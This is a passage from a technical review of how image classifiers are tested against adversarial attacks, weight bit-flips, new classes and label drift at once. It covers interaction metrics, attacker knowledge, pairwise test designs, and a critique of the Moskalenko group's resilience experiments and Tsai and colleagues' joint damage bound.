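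The sign of the interaction can also depend on how the tester predicts the combined accuracy. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) multiplies accuracies instead of adding losses. If an image classifier scores 0.9 under one corruption and 0.8 under another, the predicted score under both is 0.72, assuming the two act independently. A chi-squared test then checks whether measured accuracies differ from such predictions by more than chance. This rule counts the classifier's original errors twice. If clean accuracy is 95% and the flips do nothing, the rule predicts 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%, but the true figure is 80%. Dividing the product by the clean accuracy fixes this. In the example above, the corrected rule predicts 0.80 × 0.85 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 71.6%, while adding the losses predicts 70%. A measured 71% would therefore be a slightly positive interaction by addition and a slightly negative one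 by multiplication.

Accuracies near random guessing hide the interaction. Suppose a strong attack alone leaves 10% accuracy on a ten-class problem, and flips alone leave 60%. Adding the losses predicts an impossible accuracy of −25%. If the tester measures 10% under both, the formula gives an interaction of +35 points, but only because there was hardly any accuracy left to lose. The tester should choose threats weak enough to keep the predicted accuracy well above the guessing level.

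Detecting small interactions also requires many images. If each of the four accuracies in the example came from its own sample of 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error on the interaction would be about 4.6 points. Using the same images in all four tests usually narrows the margin.

### Random faults and deliberate attacks

If bits flip at random but an attacker chooses the sticker, the combined error rate depends on whether the attacker knows which bits have flipped. For a given image, let e(q, r) be 1 if a network with fault pattern q mislabels the image after change r, and 0 otherwise.

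An attacker who knows the fault can choose the best change r for each fault pattern q, so the error rate is the average over q of the maximum over r of e(q, r). An attacker who doesn't know the fault has to choose one change for all patterns, so the error rate is the maximum over r of the average over q of e(q, r). The error rate for the informed attacker is always at least as high, because the best change for each pattern does at least as well as any single change used for all of them, and this remains true after averaging over q.

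Suppose half of all cameras have fault pattern A and half have pattern B. One sticker fools only the cameras with A, and another fools only those with B. An attacker who knows each camera's pattern can fool all of them, while an attacker who has to put one sticker on the road for all of them can fool only half. The two attackers do equally well if a single sticker works against every pattern that any sticker can exploit. The table lists four kinds of attacker. With a perfect search and the same set of fault patterns, the error rate in each row is at least as high as in the row above.

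| What the attacker knows or controls | How the tester computes the attack |
|---|---|
| Only the undamaged network | Once, before the fault |
| How likely each fault is, but not which one occurred | Once, to raise the average loss over many damaged copies |
| The fault that occurred | Again for every damaged copy |
| The fault itself | Together with a search for the worst bits |

The second row is the most realistic for a sticker seen by thousands of cars. The tester should then score the attack on new fault patterns, since a change tuned to 20 damaged copies may work less well on others.

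With 1,000 images, 50 fault patterns and 100 steps per attack, the test in the third row requires five million gradients, compared with 100,000 for the first row. Large faulty weights can also spoil the gradient and make the search for an attack fail. An easy check is to run the attack from the first row on the damaged network too. If it causes more errors than the attack tailored to the fault, the tailored search has failed.

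### Composite image attacks

Work on attacks that combine several image changes shows how much the order can matter. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, combined an L∞ attack with changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation. Their attack searches for both the strengths and the order:

1. Start with some order of the changes.
2. Apply each change in turn, using the gradient to find the strength within its limits that raises the loss most.
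3. If the label is still correct, use the gradient to estimate which change works best in each position, and reorder them.
4. Repeat up to five times, stopping when the label changes.

The table shows the accuracy of three ImageNet classifiers of the same design as the attack gains more components.

| Changes in the attack | Ordinary training | L∞ adversarial training | Training on composite attacks |
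|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.1% | 62.4% | 60.0% |
| Hue | 50.9% | 38.1% | 51.0% |
| Hue, saturation, rotation, brightness | 25.8% | 14.4% | 42.2% |
| The same and contrast | 21.1% | 9.0% | 38.9% |
| All five and L∞ | 0.0% | 2.8% | 11.8% |

Adversarial training against L∞ changes made the network worse against the other five types of change. Training on composite attacks helped considerably, but accuracy under the full combination was still only 11.8%. The hue limit allows any colour, which is too loose for traffic signs because changing a sign's colour can change its meaning.

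Applying the contrast change before the L∞ attack made the L∞-trained network misclassify 58.2% of the images it had labelled correctly. The reverse order made it misclassify 48.8%, so a test with one fixed order could underestimate this rate by 9.4 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against L∞ attacks had 10.8% accuracy when all six changes were applied in random order and 3.7% when the attack searched for the most damaging order.

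The search method also affected the result. Optimising all the strengths at once fooled that CIFAR-10 network on 72.0% of the images it had labelled correctly, while optimising them one after another fooled it on about 96%. The joint search can in principle find anything the step-by-step search finds, so its lower rate must come from a poorer search. The accuracy measured in a simultaneous test is therefore also only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy.

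Hsiung and colleagues argue that rankings based on L∞ attacks alone are incomplete, because the rankings of ten leading RobustBench models under AutoAttack and under their composite attack correlated at only 0.36 to 0.38. This is weak evidence, because the rankings from the random-order and searched-order versions of their own attack correlated even less, at 0.16, and with ten models a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be clearly different from zero.

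### Full and pairwise designs

If each of the four threats has five levels, including "absent", there are 5⁴ = 625 combinations. Drawing 50 fault patterns for each combination that includes bit flips requires 25,125 runs in total. Applying the threats in sequence increases the number of combinations because order matters. Arif and colleagues calculate that three image corruptions at six levels give 216 combinations, or 916 if the order matters. By the same method, the four threats at five levels give 7,889 sequences.

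Software testers often reduce the number of runs with a covering array, a small set of runs that includes every combination of levels for any two factors, or any three, and so on. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out that testers must first divide continuous factors into levels. A bit error rate, for example, might be set to 0, 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%.

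Twenty-five runs can cover every pair of levels for the four threats if each threat has five levels, numbered 0 to 4. The runs pair every attack level i with every bit-flip level j. The new-class level is the remainder when i + j is divided by 5, and the drift level is the remainder when i + 2j is divided by 5. Every pair of levels for any two threats then appears exactly once. Fewer runs can't cover every pair, since two threats alone have 25 pairs.

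These 25 runs cover only 100 of the 500 combinations of levels for three threats at a time. The run with the strongest attack and the most bit flips has new-class level 3 and drift level 2, so the tester never tries all four threats at full strength. If the classifier collapses only when attack, flips and drift are all at level 4, these runs miss the collapse.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which testing combinations of two to four inputs found more than 90% of software failures. That is less reassuring here, because covering all combinations of four threats requires all 625 tests. The paper also recommends adding random tests, because a covering array can miss failures that depend on more factors than it covers.

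*M³-Test* (2026), a paper on systems that answer questions about pictures, notes that "every pair" can mean different things. Suppose an attack can use three norms at five strengths, and there are five bit-flip levels. If the tester treats norm and strength as separate factors, 25 runs can cover every pair of levels. If the tester treats each combination of norm and strength as one level of a single factor, covering every pair takes 75 runs, but those runs also cover every combination of norm, strength and bit-flip level.

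A pairwise design is also poorly suited to measuring interactions. In the scheme above, the run with the strongest attack and no bit flips has both new classes and drift at level 4, so it doesn't give the accuracy under the attack alone. To compute the interaction for every pair of threats at one strength, a tester needs 11 tests: one clean, four with a single threat and six with two. Covering all five levels takes 113 tests, still far fewer than 625.

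TestifAI uses a design of this kind for image corruptions. It runs all tests with one or two corruptions, trains a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on the results, and predicts accuracy under three or four. On five tasks, including German traffic signs, the reported error for groups of tests was below 7 percentage points overall but reached 10.9 points in a region where three severe corruptions occurred together. A random forest can't predict an accuracy lower than any in its training data, so it may miss a sudden collapse. Arif and colleagues also chose the forest's settings using measured results with three corruptions, which a tester trying to avoid those tests wouldn't have.

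### Searching for damaging combinations

A tester can also search for the worst combinations instead of covering the whole space. Maximising damage alone tends to find images so degraded that nobody could recognise them. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTNAV*, therefore look for combinations of corruptions that reduce accuracy a lot but leave the images similar to the originals. They want the Pareto front, the set of combinations for which no other combination is at least as good on both goals and better on one. The search proceeds as follows:

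1. Test 110 random combinations, recording the loss of accuracy and the similarity to the original images.
2. Create new combinations by mixing the levels of earlier ones and changing some at random.
3. Test any that are new.
4. Keep the 110 that come closest to the front, preferring ones that differ in damage and similarity.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

They tested an image classifier with 86.7% clean accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, using noise, blur, brightness and pixelation at six levels each. To check the search, they also ran all 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, 27 of which were on the front. With a similarity measure that compares each image with its original, 18 of the 27 combined two or more corruptions, and with a measure that compares whole sets of images, 23 did. Testing each corruption alone would have missed all of these combinations.

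Across Tiny-ImageNet and three text and code benchmarks, TESTNAV had to test 35.8% to 89.3% of all combinations to find the whole front, a modest reduction in testing. It found the Tiny-ImageNet front sooner than random search or two simpler searches, but at least one of the simpler searches was better on some text and code benchmarks. Arif and colleagues tuned TESTNAV's settings on the same four benchmarks, using the known fronts, so it may do less well on a new problem.

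All the image corruptions in these experiments leave the weights and the correct labels unchanged. An image similarity score would be perfect for any combination of bit flips in the weights and label changes, because neither alters the image. To search across all four threats, the tester would need a different second goal, such as how likely each combination is to occur in use.

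## An experiment with all four threats on one classifier

Moskalenko, Kharchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Model and Training Method of the Resilient Image Classifier*, tested one design of classifier against weight faults, adversarial attacks, new classes and real concept drift. They noted that earlier work had not considered several disturbances at once, but they too applied each threat separately. Their experiment is still a useful starting point because they measured recovery from all four threats on the same two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

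### A classifier built around prototypes

The classifier is a ResNet-50 divided into four sections, each of which can produce a label of its own. At the end of a section, the network describes the image with 64 numbers between 0 and 1, and training pushes these numbers towards exactly 0 or 1. For each class, the classifier also stores a prototype, which is a typical list of 64 numbers, and the radius of a sphere around it. Its confidence that an image with features z belongs to class k is

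μ_k(z) = 1 − d(z, p_k) ÷ (64 × r_k),

where p_k is the prototype, d is the squared distance and r_k sets the size of the sphere. The confidence is 1 at the prototype, 0 at the edge of the sphere and negative outside it.

With ten classes, r_k starts at about 0.28, so 64 × r_k is about 17.8. If the features and the prototype contain only 0s and 1s, d is the number of places where they differ. An image that differs in three places has a confidence of 0.83, and one that differs in five has a confidence of 0.72. The program labels an image only if its confidence is above 0.8, so it would label the first image but not the second.

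If the program isn't confident in any class, it tries a broader label, which for CIFAR-10 is "animal" or "vehicle". If that fails, it rejects the image and sends it to a person to label. When an early section is confident, the program skips the later ones to save time. During training, the early sections learn to imitate the last one, and an extra term in the loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart.

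To detect weight faults, the program stores 128 labelled images and the network's loss on them. It runs these images again alongside each new batch and starts retraining if the loss has changed by more than 0.01. The program updates the stored images and their loss only after retraining. The images stay the same between updates, so snow or an unfamiliar sign on the road can't cause a false alarm. Moskalenko and colleagues report that this check detected the faults in every experiment.

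### Accuracy under faults and attacks

In the fault test, the "fault rate" is the share of weight tensors in which the tester flips one random bit. A tensor here is an array of weights, and a layer has one or more. Moskalenko and colleagues repeated each test 1,000 times with different flips and reported medians. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, starting from a clean accuracy of 99.3%.

| Fault rate | Accuracy under faults | Accuracy after retraining | Recovery steps |
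|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.1% | 12 |
| 0.3 | 85.2% | 97.1% | 32 |
| 0.4 | 80.1% | 92.1% | 49 |
| 0.6 | 53.2% | 85.1% | 81 |

These fault rates are the share of weight tensors with one flipped bit, not bit error rates. A standard ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million weights in about 160 tensors, so a rate of 0.3 comes to only about 48 flipped bits. The lead author's follow-up paper, *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Resilience Optimization of Artificial Intelligence System* (Moskalenko, 2023), defines the fault rate as the share of individual weights with a flipped bit, so the same rate would mean more than seven million flips.

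The larger number is hard to believe, because an ordinary ResNet-18 in the follow-up kept 75.4% accuracy at a fault rate of 0.6. If its weights were 32-bit floats, about 200,000 of the flips would have hit a top exponent bit, and Hong and colleagues found that a single such flip does serious harm in nearly half of all weights. Using 8-bit integers wouldn't explain the result either, because the bit error rate would be 7.5%, and the unhardened network that Stutz and colleagues tested had already dropped to 68% at a rate of 1%. The real number of flips was probably far smaller, but without knowing it, nobody can compare these results with other fault tests.

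In the fault test, retraining stops when the loss on the 128 stored images is almost back to its old value or has not fallen for five steps. At a fault rate of 0.6, progress stopped after 81 steps, with the classifier still 14 points less accurate than before the fault. Moskalenko and colleagues also drew new faults before every training batch to simplify the simulation. So the network was learning to tolerate changing faults, whereas in a real camera, retraining would usually have to repair one fixed set of damaged weights. The experiment doesn't compare retraining with reloading a clean copy of the weights.

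The attacks used covariance matrix adaptation, a black-box search. One version could change a limited number of pixels (L0), and the other every pixel by a limited amount (L∞). Moskalenko's follow-up gives the L∞ limits in brightness levels out of 255. The table again shows medians for CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 98.1%. Precision is the share of returned labels that are right.

| Attack limit | Accuracy, L0 | Accuracy, L∞ | Precision, L∞ | Recovery steps, L∞ |
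|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 97.8% | 18 |
| 3 | 85.1% | 76.2% | 97.5% | 45 |
| 6 | 78.1% | 68.0% | 94.9% | 111 |

The high precision suggests that the attack mostly made the classifier reject images. With 76.2% accuracy and 97.5% precision, the program would have returned a label for about 78% of the images, and only about 2% of all images would have received a wrong one. For a sign camera, rejecting a stop sign may be less dangerous than reading it as "speed limit 80", but it is still unsafe if the car then ignores the sign. An attacker who searched specifically for confident wrong labels might cause many more of them.

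The search was weak. In Moskalenko's follow-up, the same search method left an undefended ResNet-18 with 74.8% accuracy at an L∞ limit of 10 levels, whereas Hou and Liu used projected gradient descent to reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to 0.00% at only 8 levels. The 76.2% is therefore a very loose upper bound on accuracy under an L∞ attack of 3 levels.

Moskalenko and colleagues chose black-box attacks so that the test would not depend on a particular network's gradients or design. Because these attacks don't use gradients, gradient masking can't distort their results. This advantage justifies adding black-box attacks, but not leaving out white-box ones. Since the classifier's features are nearly binary, its gradients may well be flat, so a fair white-box test would need an adaptive attack.

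Recovery from an attack also differs from recovery from a fault. Moskalenko and colleagues retrained the network on attacked images, 10% of them labeled, until it regained 95% of its earlier accuracy. They describe only one set of attacked images. If they did not generate new ones against the retrained network, it may have recovered only against the old attacks.

### New classes and swapped labels

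To test class addition, the researchers trained the network without one or two of the classes, then fine-tuned it on labelled images that included them. They gave each new class a prototype from a list of unused patterns. To test real drift, they swapped the labels of two or three classes. The program detects drift when 50 labelled images of one class fall inside the sphere of another, then resets the prototypes of those classes to random numbers.

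| Change | Steps, CIFAR-10 | Training from scratch ÷ recovery, CIFAR-10 | Steps, CIFAR-100 | Training from scratch ÷ recovery, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One new class | 33 | 73 | 38 | 74 |
| Two new classes | 56 | 43 | 62 | 48 |
| Labels swapped between two classes | 73 | 38 | 75 | 40 |
| Labels swapped among three classes | 95 | 29 | 97 | 33 |

These step counts are for the slowest combination of classes, while the figures for faults and attacks are medians. Moskalenko and colleagues claim that adapting takes "more than 32 times" fewer steps than training from scratch. This is true in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, swapping three CIFAR-10 labels took 95 steps against 2,800 from scratch, about 29 times fewer.

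Each step uses a batch of 128 images, so 33 steps use up to 4,224 distinct labelled images and 95 steps use up to 12,160. An operator who wants to teach a camera the new R-118 sign might have to wait a long time to collect that many.

It's also unclear what the network had learned by the time it counted as recovered. The criterion was again 95% of the earlier accuracy, so a CIFAR-10 classifier that had been 98% accurate on every class would count as recovered at 93.1%. If it kept its accuracy on nine old classes, those would contribute 88.2 points, and it could reach 93.1% while getting about half of the images of the new class wrong. After a swap of two labels, 74% accuracy on the swapped classes would be enough.

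On CIFAR-100, the criterion would be almost meaningless, because the classifier would pass before it had learned anything about the new class. Clean accuracy is 89%, so the target is 84.6%, and the 99 old classes alone contribute 88.1 points. Since Moskalenko and colleagues report 38 steps, they may have measured accuracy only on the affected classes, or the count may come from their other stopping rule, which ends adaptation after ten steps without improvement. They don't report separate accuracies for old and new classes, so the experiment doesn't measure forgetting.

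Another weakness of the drift test is that the program resets the two prototypes to random numbers, which discards information the network already has. Exchanging the prototypes would undo a pure swap at once. The 73 steps may therefore be due more to the reset than to how hard the change is to learn.

### The best network depends on the measure

Moskalenko and colleagues also tried other versions of the classifier on CIFAR-10. They replaced the ResNet blocks with blocks from Swin, a kind of vision transformer, and replaced the prototypes with a dense layer, the usual final layer that multiplies features by weights. They tested each version at a fault rate of 0.3 and under the L∞ attack with a limit of 3. The last row gives the results when only the label from the final section is used.

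| Version | Accuracy under faults | Recovery steps after faults | Accuracy under attack | Recovery steps after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, prototypes | 85.2% | 25 | 76.2% | 41 |
| ResNet, dense layer | 83.1% | 45 | 71.2% | 83 |
| Swin, prototypes | 84.9% | 55 | 78.2% | 95 |
| Swin, dense layer | 84.1% | 95 | 72.2% | 173 |
| ResNet, prototypes, final section only | 80.2% | 151 | 72.3% | 270 |

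Swin with prototypes was two points more accurate than ResNet under attack, but took more than twice as many steps to recover. On these figures, an operator who can't retrain a camera on the road would prefer Swin, while one who can retrain it every night might prefer ResNet. ResNet was slightly more accurate under weight faults and recovered from them in less than half as many steps.

The 1,000 repetitions make the two-point difference look more certain than it is. They vary the disturbance, but Moskalenko and colleagues don't report how much the results vary when the same design is trained again. Two training runs of the same network could easily differ by two points. The differences in recovery are larger, so they are more convincing.

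The labels from the early sections sped up recovery from faults the most, cutting it from 151 steps to 25. For new classes and swapped labels, they saved only 17% to 27% of the steps on CIFAR-10. Moskalenko and colleagues describe this as needing 20% less labelled data, which is about right on average but too high for most individual cases.

### Gaps and contradictions in the results

The ResNet version with prototypes had an accuracy of 85.2% under one threat and 76.2% under the other, so it classified between 61.4% and 76.2% of images correctly in both tests. Moskalenko and colleagues didn't test the two threats together, so the accuracy under both at once is unknown.

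The comparison is also limited to variants of the proposed classifier. None of them was hardened with adversarial training, training with random bit flips or error-correcting memory. The experiment supports the claim that prototypes and early outputs help within this design, but not the paper's broader claim that the classifier performs better than "the conventional approach", unless that means an ordinary network with no protection.

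Several of the reported numbers are inconsistent. Recovery at fault rate 0.3 takes 32 steps in the main fault results but 25 in the comparison of versions. For the L∞ attack with a limit of 3, the figures are 45 and 41. These are medians of 1,000 runs with a small spread, so chance probably doesn't explain the differences.

In the fault results, clean accuracy is 99.3% on CIFAR-10's ten classes and 98.0% on the broader "animal or vehicle" label. In the attack results, it is 98.1% and 99.5%. Telling animals from vehicles should be easier than telling ten classes apart, so the fault results may have two columns swapped, at least for the clean network. If the two sets of results come from different training runs instead, the experiment did not test the same classifier against both threats.

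Both clean accuracies are also surprisingly high for a ResNet-50 trained on 35,000 small images. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks of Stutz and colleagues reached about 95.6%. Pre-training on ImageNet could explain part of the difference, and the paper's data statement lists ImageNet without explaining its use.

A companion paper suggests a more worrying explanation, that accuracy may have been measured on training images. *Image Classifier Resilient to Adversarial Attacks, Fault Injections and Concept Drift* (Moskalenko, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar classifier and described the recovery curves as tests on "dataset_base", its name for the 70% of the training images used to build the network. It refers to test data elsewhere, so this may be a slip. If it isn't, the results overstate how well the classifier would do on new images.

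### One score for loss and recovery

In the companion paper, Moskalenko and colleagues combine the loss of performance and the speed of recovery in one number, the integral resilience indicator. In the simple form that the group used later, it is

R = (P_1 + P_2 + … + P_T) ÷ (T × P_0),

where P_0 is the accuracy before the disturbance, P_t is the accuracy after t training steps, and T is the length of the observation period. A classifier that loses nothing scores 1.

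Classifiers that behave very differently can have the same score. Suppose classifier A falls to 95% of its earlier accuracy and stays there, while classifier B falls to 50% for four steps and then recovers completely. The table shows how their scores depend on T.

| Observation period | R for A | R for B |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 40 steps | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 200 steps | 0.95 | 0.99 |

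Which classifier looks better therefore depends on the choice of T. The companion paper uses 200 batches of 128 images, and Moskalenko's follow-up uses 40 batches of four, so scores from the two can't be compared. Moskalenko and colleagues suggest setting T to the average time between disturbances or to the longest acceptable recovery time. Either is sensible for a real camera, but neither was the basis for T in these experiments. The companion paper chose 200 batches to cover the test data, and the follow-up used 40 because that was the number of small batches available.

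Dividing by P_0 removes clean accuracy from the score, so a classifier that labels 60% of images correctly with or without a threat scores a perfect 1. The companion paper therefore proposes maximising a weighted sum of R and the performance without threats, but this requires choosing a weight.

For the ten-class labels, with 64 features per image, the companion paper reports a median R of 0.945 at a fault rate of 0.3 and 0.954 under an L∞ attack with a limit of 3. It measures performance by an information measure, based on each class's error rates, instead of by accuracy. At a fault rate of 0.6, the classifier did not regain 95% of its performance within 200 batches, and the paper leaves the score blank. Omitting such scores is a mistake in a comparison of resilience, because R can be calculated whether or not the classifier recovers, and the omissions remove the worst results.

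Judged by R, new classes appear harder to handle than drift, even though the classifier recovered from them faster in the main experiment. The slowest recovery there took 33 steps after adding one class and 73 after swapping two labels. In the companion paper, the lowest R was 0.88 for a new class ("bird") and 0.95 for a swap ("truck" and "automobile"). The two papers trained the classifier with different loss functions, which may account for some of the difference. But a deep drop in performance followed by a quick recovery can also produce a lower R than a shallower drop that lasts longer, so neither R nor recovery time can replace the full recovery curve.

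An average R can also hide rare failures. In their review of resilience, Moskalenko and colleagues therefore propose a statistical test of how often R falls below a chosen minimum. By their formula, a test with a tolerance of five percentage points and a significance level of 0.05 requires about 14,400 trials, each a complete disturbance and recovery. They also describe a method that ends the test earlier when the failure rate is clearly above or below the permitted rate.

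### Learning to recover from several threats

Moskalenko's 2023 experiment includes the hardened rivals that the earlier one lacked. It starts from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a clean accuracy of 92.5%, and leaves its weights unchanged. Small extra layers run in parallel with the network's blocks and correct their outputs. Some of these layers, the tuners, adapt after a disturbance. The others, the meta-tuners, learn beforehand how to make that adaptation work well. This is meta-learning, or training a network to learn quickly. One round proceeds as follows:

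1. Choose a type of disturbance at random: bit flips, an adversarial attack or a new task with ten classes from CIFAR-100.
2. Generate several versions of that disturbance.
3. For each version, adapt the tuners for 40 steps.
4. Use the results to update the starting point of the tuners and meta-tuners, so that the next adaptation goes better.

Each round uses one type of disturbance, so the method learns from several threats but never from two at once. The tests also apply them separately. Moskalenko separates the threats during training because an attack designed for the original network may no longer be relevant once faults have changed its weights. But the trainer could recompute the attack on the damaged network, so the threats could still be combined if the steps were ordered carefully.

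The main comparison models have the same extra layers, trained only with faults or only with attacks. Averaged over the levels tested, meta-learning raised R by about five points compared with either fault training or adversarial training. For the fault test, the table compares the accuracy right after the bit flips with the average accuracy over the next 40 steps, calculated as R times the clean accuracy.

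| Fault rate | Fault-trained, after the flips | Fault-trained, average over 40 steps | Meta-learned, after the flips | Meta-learned, average over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.2% | 91.8% |
| 0.3 | 87.6% | 87.6% | 89.1% | 90.4% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 81.9% | 86.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.6 | 80.1% | 77.1% | 84.9% | 85.4% |

If P_0 is the clean accuracy of each network, as the formula implies, the fault-trained rival did not recover. At fault rates of 0.5 and 0.6, its average accuracy was three to four points lower during the recovery phase than before it. Retraining on batches of four images apparently made the network worse. Without this retraining, its R at a fault rate of 0.5 would have been 0.92 instead of the reported 0.88. The meta-learned network scored 0.955, so about half of its advantage at that rate comes from a harmful retraining step that an operator could have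 skipped.

The adversarially trained comparison network shows the same pattern at attack limits of 1, 3 and 5 brightness levels. Its training was also mild, using the one-step FGSM attack with a limit of 3 levels, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on RobustBench have to withstand changes of 8 levels. At a limit of 10 levels, it was only 1.1 points more accurate than the network with no extra layers. Outperforming it is therefore weak evidence of an advantage over good adversarial training.

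A second version of the method updates the layers with an evolution strategy, which can improve R directly even though R has no useful gradient. At a fault rate of 0.3, its R was slightly higher (0.979 compared with 0.971), but it took 233 rounds of training instead of 150. Its accuracy under the weakest attack was 93.5%, higher than its clean accuracy of 92.7%. An attack should never raise accuracy, because a competent attacker would leave an image unchanged if every change made the right label more likely. The increase is another sign that the attack's search was too weak to measure robustness.

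Moskalenko also reports two accuracies for what seems to be the same meta-learned network at an attack limit of 10 levels, 77.7% in the comparison with adversarial training and 80.7% in a comparison with ordinary meta-learning. This three-point discrepancy matters because many of the reported advantages are no larger.

In the test with new tasks, meta-learning raised the average R from 0.933 to 0.981 across five sets of ten unfamiliar classes. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain what it uses as P_0 when the classes are new. A network that has just received ten new classes should begin near 10% accuracy, so averaging above 90% of the old accuracy within 40 small batches would be almost impossible.

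### Adapting while in use

Moskalenko, Moskalenko and colleagues, in *Resilience-aware MLOps for resource-constrained AI-system*, a workshop paper from 2024, tested a similar method over a simulated working life. They used MobileViT, a small network for devices with little computing power, and compared four versions. Each version keeps the features of the previous one and adds another:

- Version 0 is an ordinary network that the operator fine-tunes with new labels.
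- Version 1 adds extra layers prepared by meta-learning.
- Version 2 adds calibration, which adjusts the network's stated confidence to match how often it is right.
- Version 3 adds test-time adaptation.

The program uses test-time adaptation when the network is uncertain about an image. It makes several altered copies of the image, averages the network's label probabilities across them, and adjusts the extra layers so that this average favours one label more clearly. If the network is still uncertain, the program passes the image to a person.

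They divided the CIFAR-10 test images into four parts to represent successive periods of use. The first part was clean, the next two had a disturbance, and the last had a stronger one. After each of the first three parts, the operator labelled the 10% of images with the highest uncertainty and fine-tuned the network on them. The table shows accuracy on all images in the first two periods. The fault rate was 0.1 and the L∞ limit was 3.

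| Version | Clean | First period with faults | First period with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.5% | 80.2% | 72.0% |
| 1: With meta-learning | 92.9% | 85.2% | 78.2% |
| 2: With calibration | 93.8% | 86.0% | 80.5% |
| 3: With test-time adaptation | 93.8% | 92.0% | 85.0% |

Test-time adaptation helped most against faults, adding six points. The result under attack needs more caution because the search ran for only ten generations to save computing time. Also, if the attacker designed the images for the unadapted network, the improvement may disappear against an attacker who includes adaptation in the search.

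The results for the later periods are much less reliable. For versions 1 and 2, all eight accuracies in the last two periods are identical for faults and attacks, to three decimal places. Two different disturbances are very unlikely to produce the same eight numbers, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Moskalenko and colleagues also write that the stronger attack lowered accuracy in every version, but in their figures it rose from 78.7% to 81.9% for version 0 and from 89.0% to 92.3% for version 3. Fine-tuning between the periods could explain the rise.

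This design is partly sequential, because the network carries what it has learned from one period into the next. But each simulated life has only one kind of threat, so the design can't show whether learning to resist attacks makes the network more sensitive to later faults. In a separate test of task change, meta-learning raised R from 0.751 to 0.830. The description of that test refers to all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 in one place, ten of them in another, and medical images in the results caption.

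The later experiments have the same lead author, attack method and datasets as the 2022 one, so their broad agreement that prepared networks recover faster is not independent confirmation. Another team could check the central claim with fairly little effort by training the 2022 classifier several times, counting the flipped bits and adding a white-box attack.

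## Attacks and weight faults at the same time

Moskalenko's group never combined attacks with weight faults. Only a few other groups have, mostly on small networks. One reason may be that researchers have studied damaged weights less than altered images. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) cites many papers on corrupted images but notes that few have considered random noise in the weights.

### A limit on the joint damage

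Tsai and colleagues believed their 2021 paper was the first to study deliberate changes to the image and the weights together. They followed the error through the network to derive a limit on how far such changes can shift the gap between two labels' scores.

Each sum in a layer uses one row of weights. If no input changes by more than 0.1 and the absolute values of the weights in the row add up to 2, the sum can't change by more than 0.2. The function that the network then applies, such as ReLU, never makes the change larger. The largest of these row totals therefore limits how much the layer can magnify an error.

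Suppose an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε_x and every weight in one layer, layer N, by up to ε_N. Unless N is the last layer, the wrong label can gain at most

D × R_after × [ε_N × S + ε_x × R_before × (R_N + d_N × ε_N)]

on the correct one. The terms are:

- S is the sum of the values that enter layer N when the image is unaltered. A changed weight does more damage if it multiplies a larger value.
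- R_before is the product of the largest row totals in the layers before N, which magnify the change to the image.
- R_N is the largest row total in layer N. Each row has d_N weights, so changing them can raise its total by up to d_N × ε_N.
- R_after is the product of the largest row totals in the layers between N and the last one.
- D is the sum of the absolute differences between the last layer's weights for the two labels.

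An invented example with four layers shows the size of each part. The attacker changes pixels by up to 0.05 and the second layer's weights by up to 0.01. Each row in that layer has 128 weights, S is 20, D is 2, and each of the largest row totals is 2.

| Part of the limit | Calculation | Largest gain for the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Image change alone | 0.05 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 | 0.80 |
| Weight change alone | 0.01 × 20 × 2 × 2 | 0.80 |
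| Extra when both are present | 0.05 × 2 × (128 × 0.01) × 2 × 2 | 0.51 |

If the correct label leads by 2.0, neither an attack nor a weight fault can overturn it alone, and the separate limits on how much each can reduce the lead add up to 1.60. But the limit when both occur together is 2.11, so the label is no longer guaranteed.

When the weights in every layer can change, the limit is the sum of two terms, τ and ζ. The first covers the altered image as it passes through the altered weights:

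τ = ε_x × (D + 2 d_L ε_L) × (R_1 + d_1 ε_1) × … × (R_{L−1} + d_{L−1} ε_{L−1}),

where L is the number of layers. The second, ζ, adds up the effects of each layer's weight changes on the unaltered image. It doesn't contain ε_x, so all the extra damage from having both threats is in τ.

The limit holds for any network of this kind, but it is very loose because it assumes that every layer magnifies the error as much as its worst row allows. With row totals of 2, four layers can magnify a pixel change 16 times, and 50 layers about 10^15 times, so the limit is useless for a deep network.

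The formula also suits rounding errors better than bit flips. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight at a scale of 0.01 moves the weight by 1.28. Covering that one flip would require an ε_N of 1.28, and the formula would then allow for every weight in the layer moving that far.

### Training against both

Tsai and colleagues also used the two terms as penalties in training. The new loss is

usual loss + α × τ + β × ζ,

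with τ and ζ calculated for whichever wrong label makes each largest. The trainer sets α and β to decide how much each penalty counts.

They chose penalties because they considered adversarial training on weights meaningless, since the attacker's search and the training step would both change the same weights. That is too strong, because Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues trained networks on chosen bit flips and made them more resistant. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021), a companion paper on weight changes alone, more reasonably calls such training "not straightforward".

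The experiments used MNIST digits and a network with four dense layers. The joint attack took 100 steps of projected gradient descent, each moving the pixels by 0.01 and the weights by 0.0005. It computed each gradient using the image and weights as altered so far. Tsai and colleagues measured accuracy over a range of limits on the image and weight changes and summarised the results as an area, which is larger if accuracy stays high as the limits grow.

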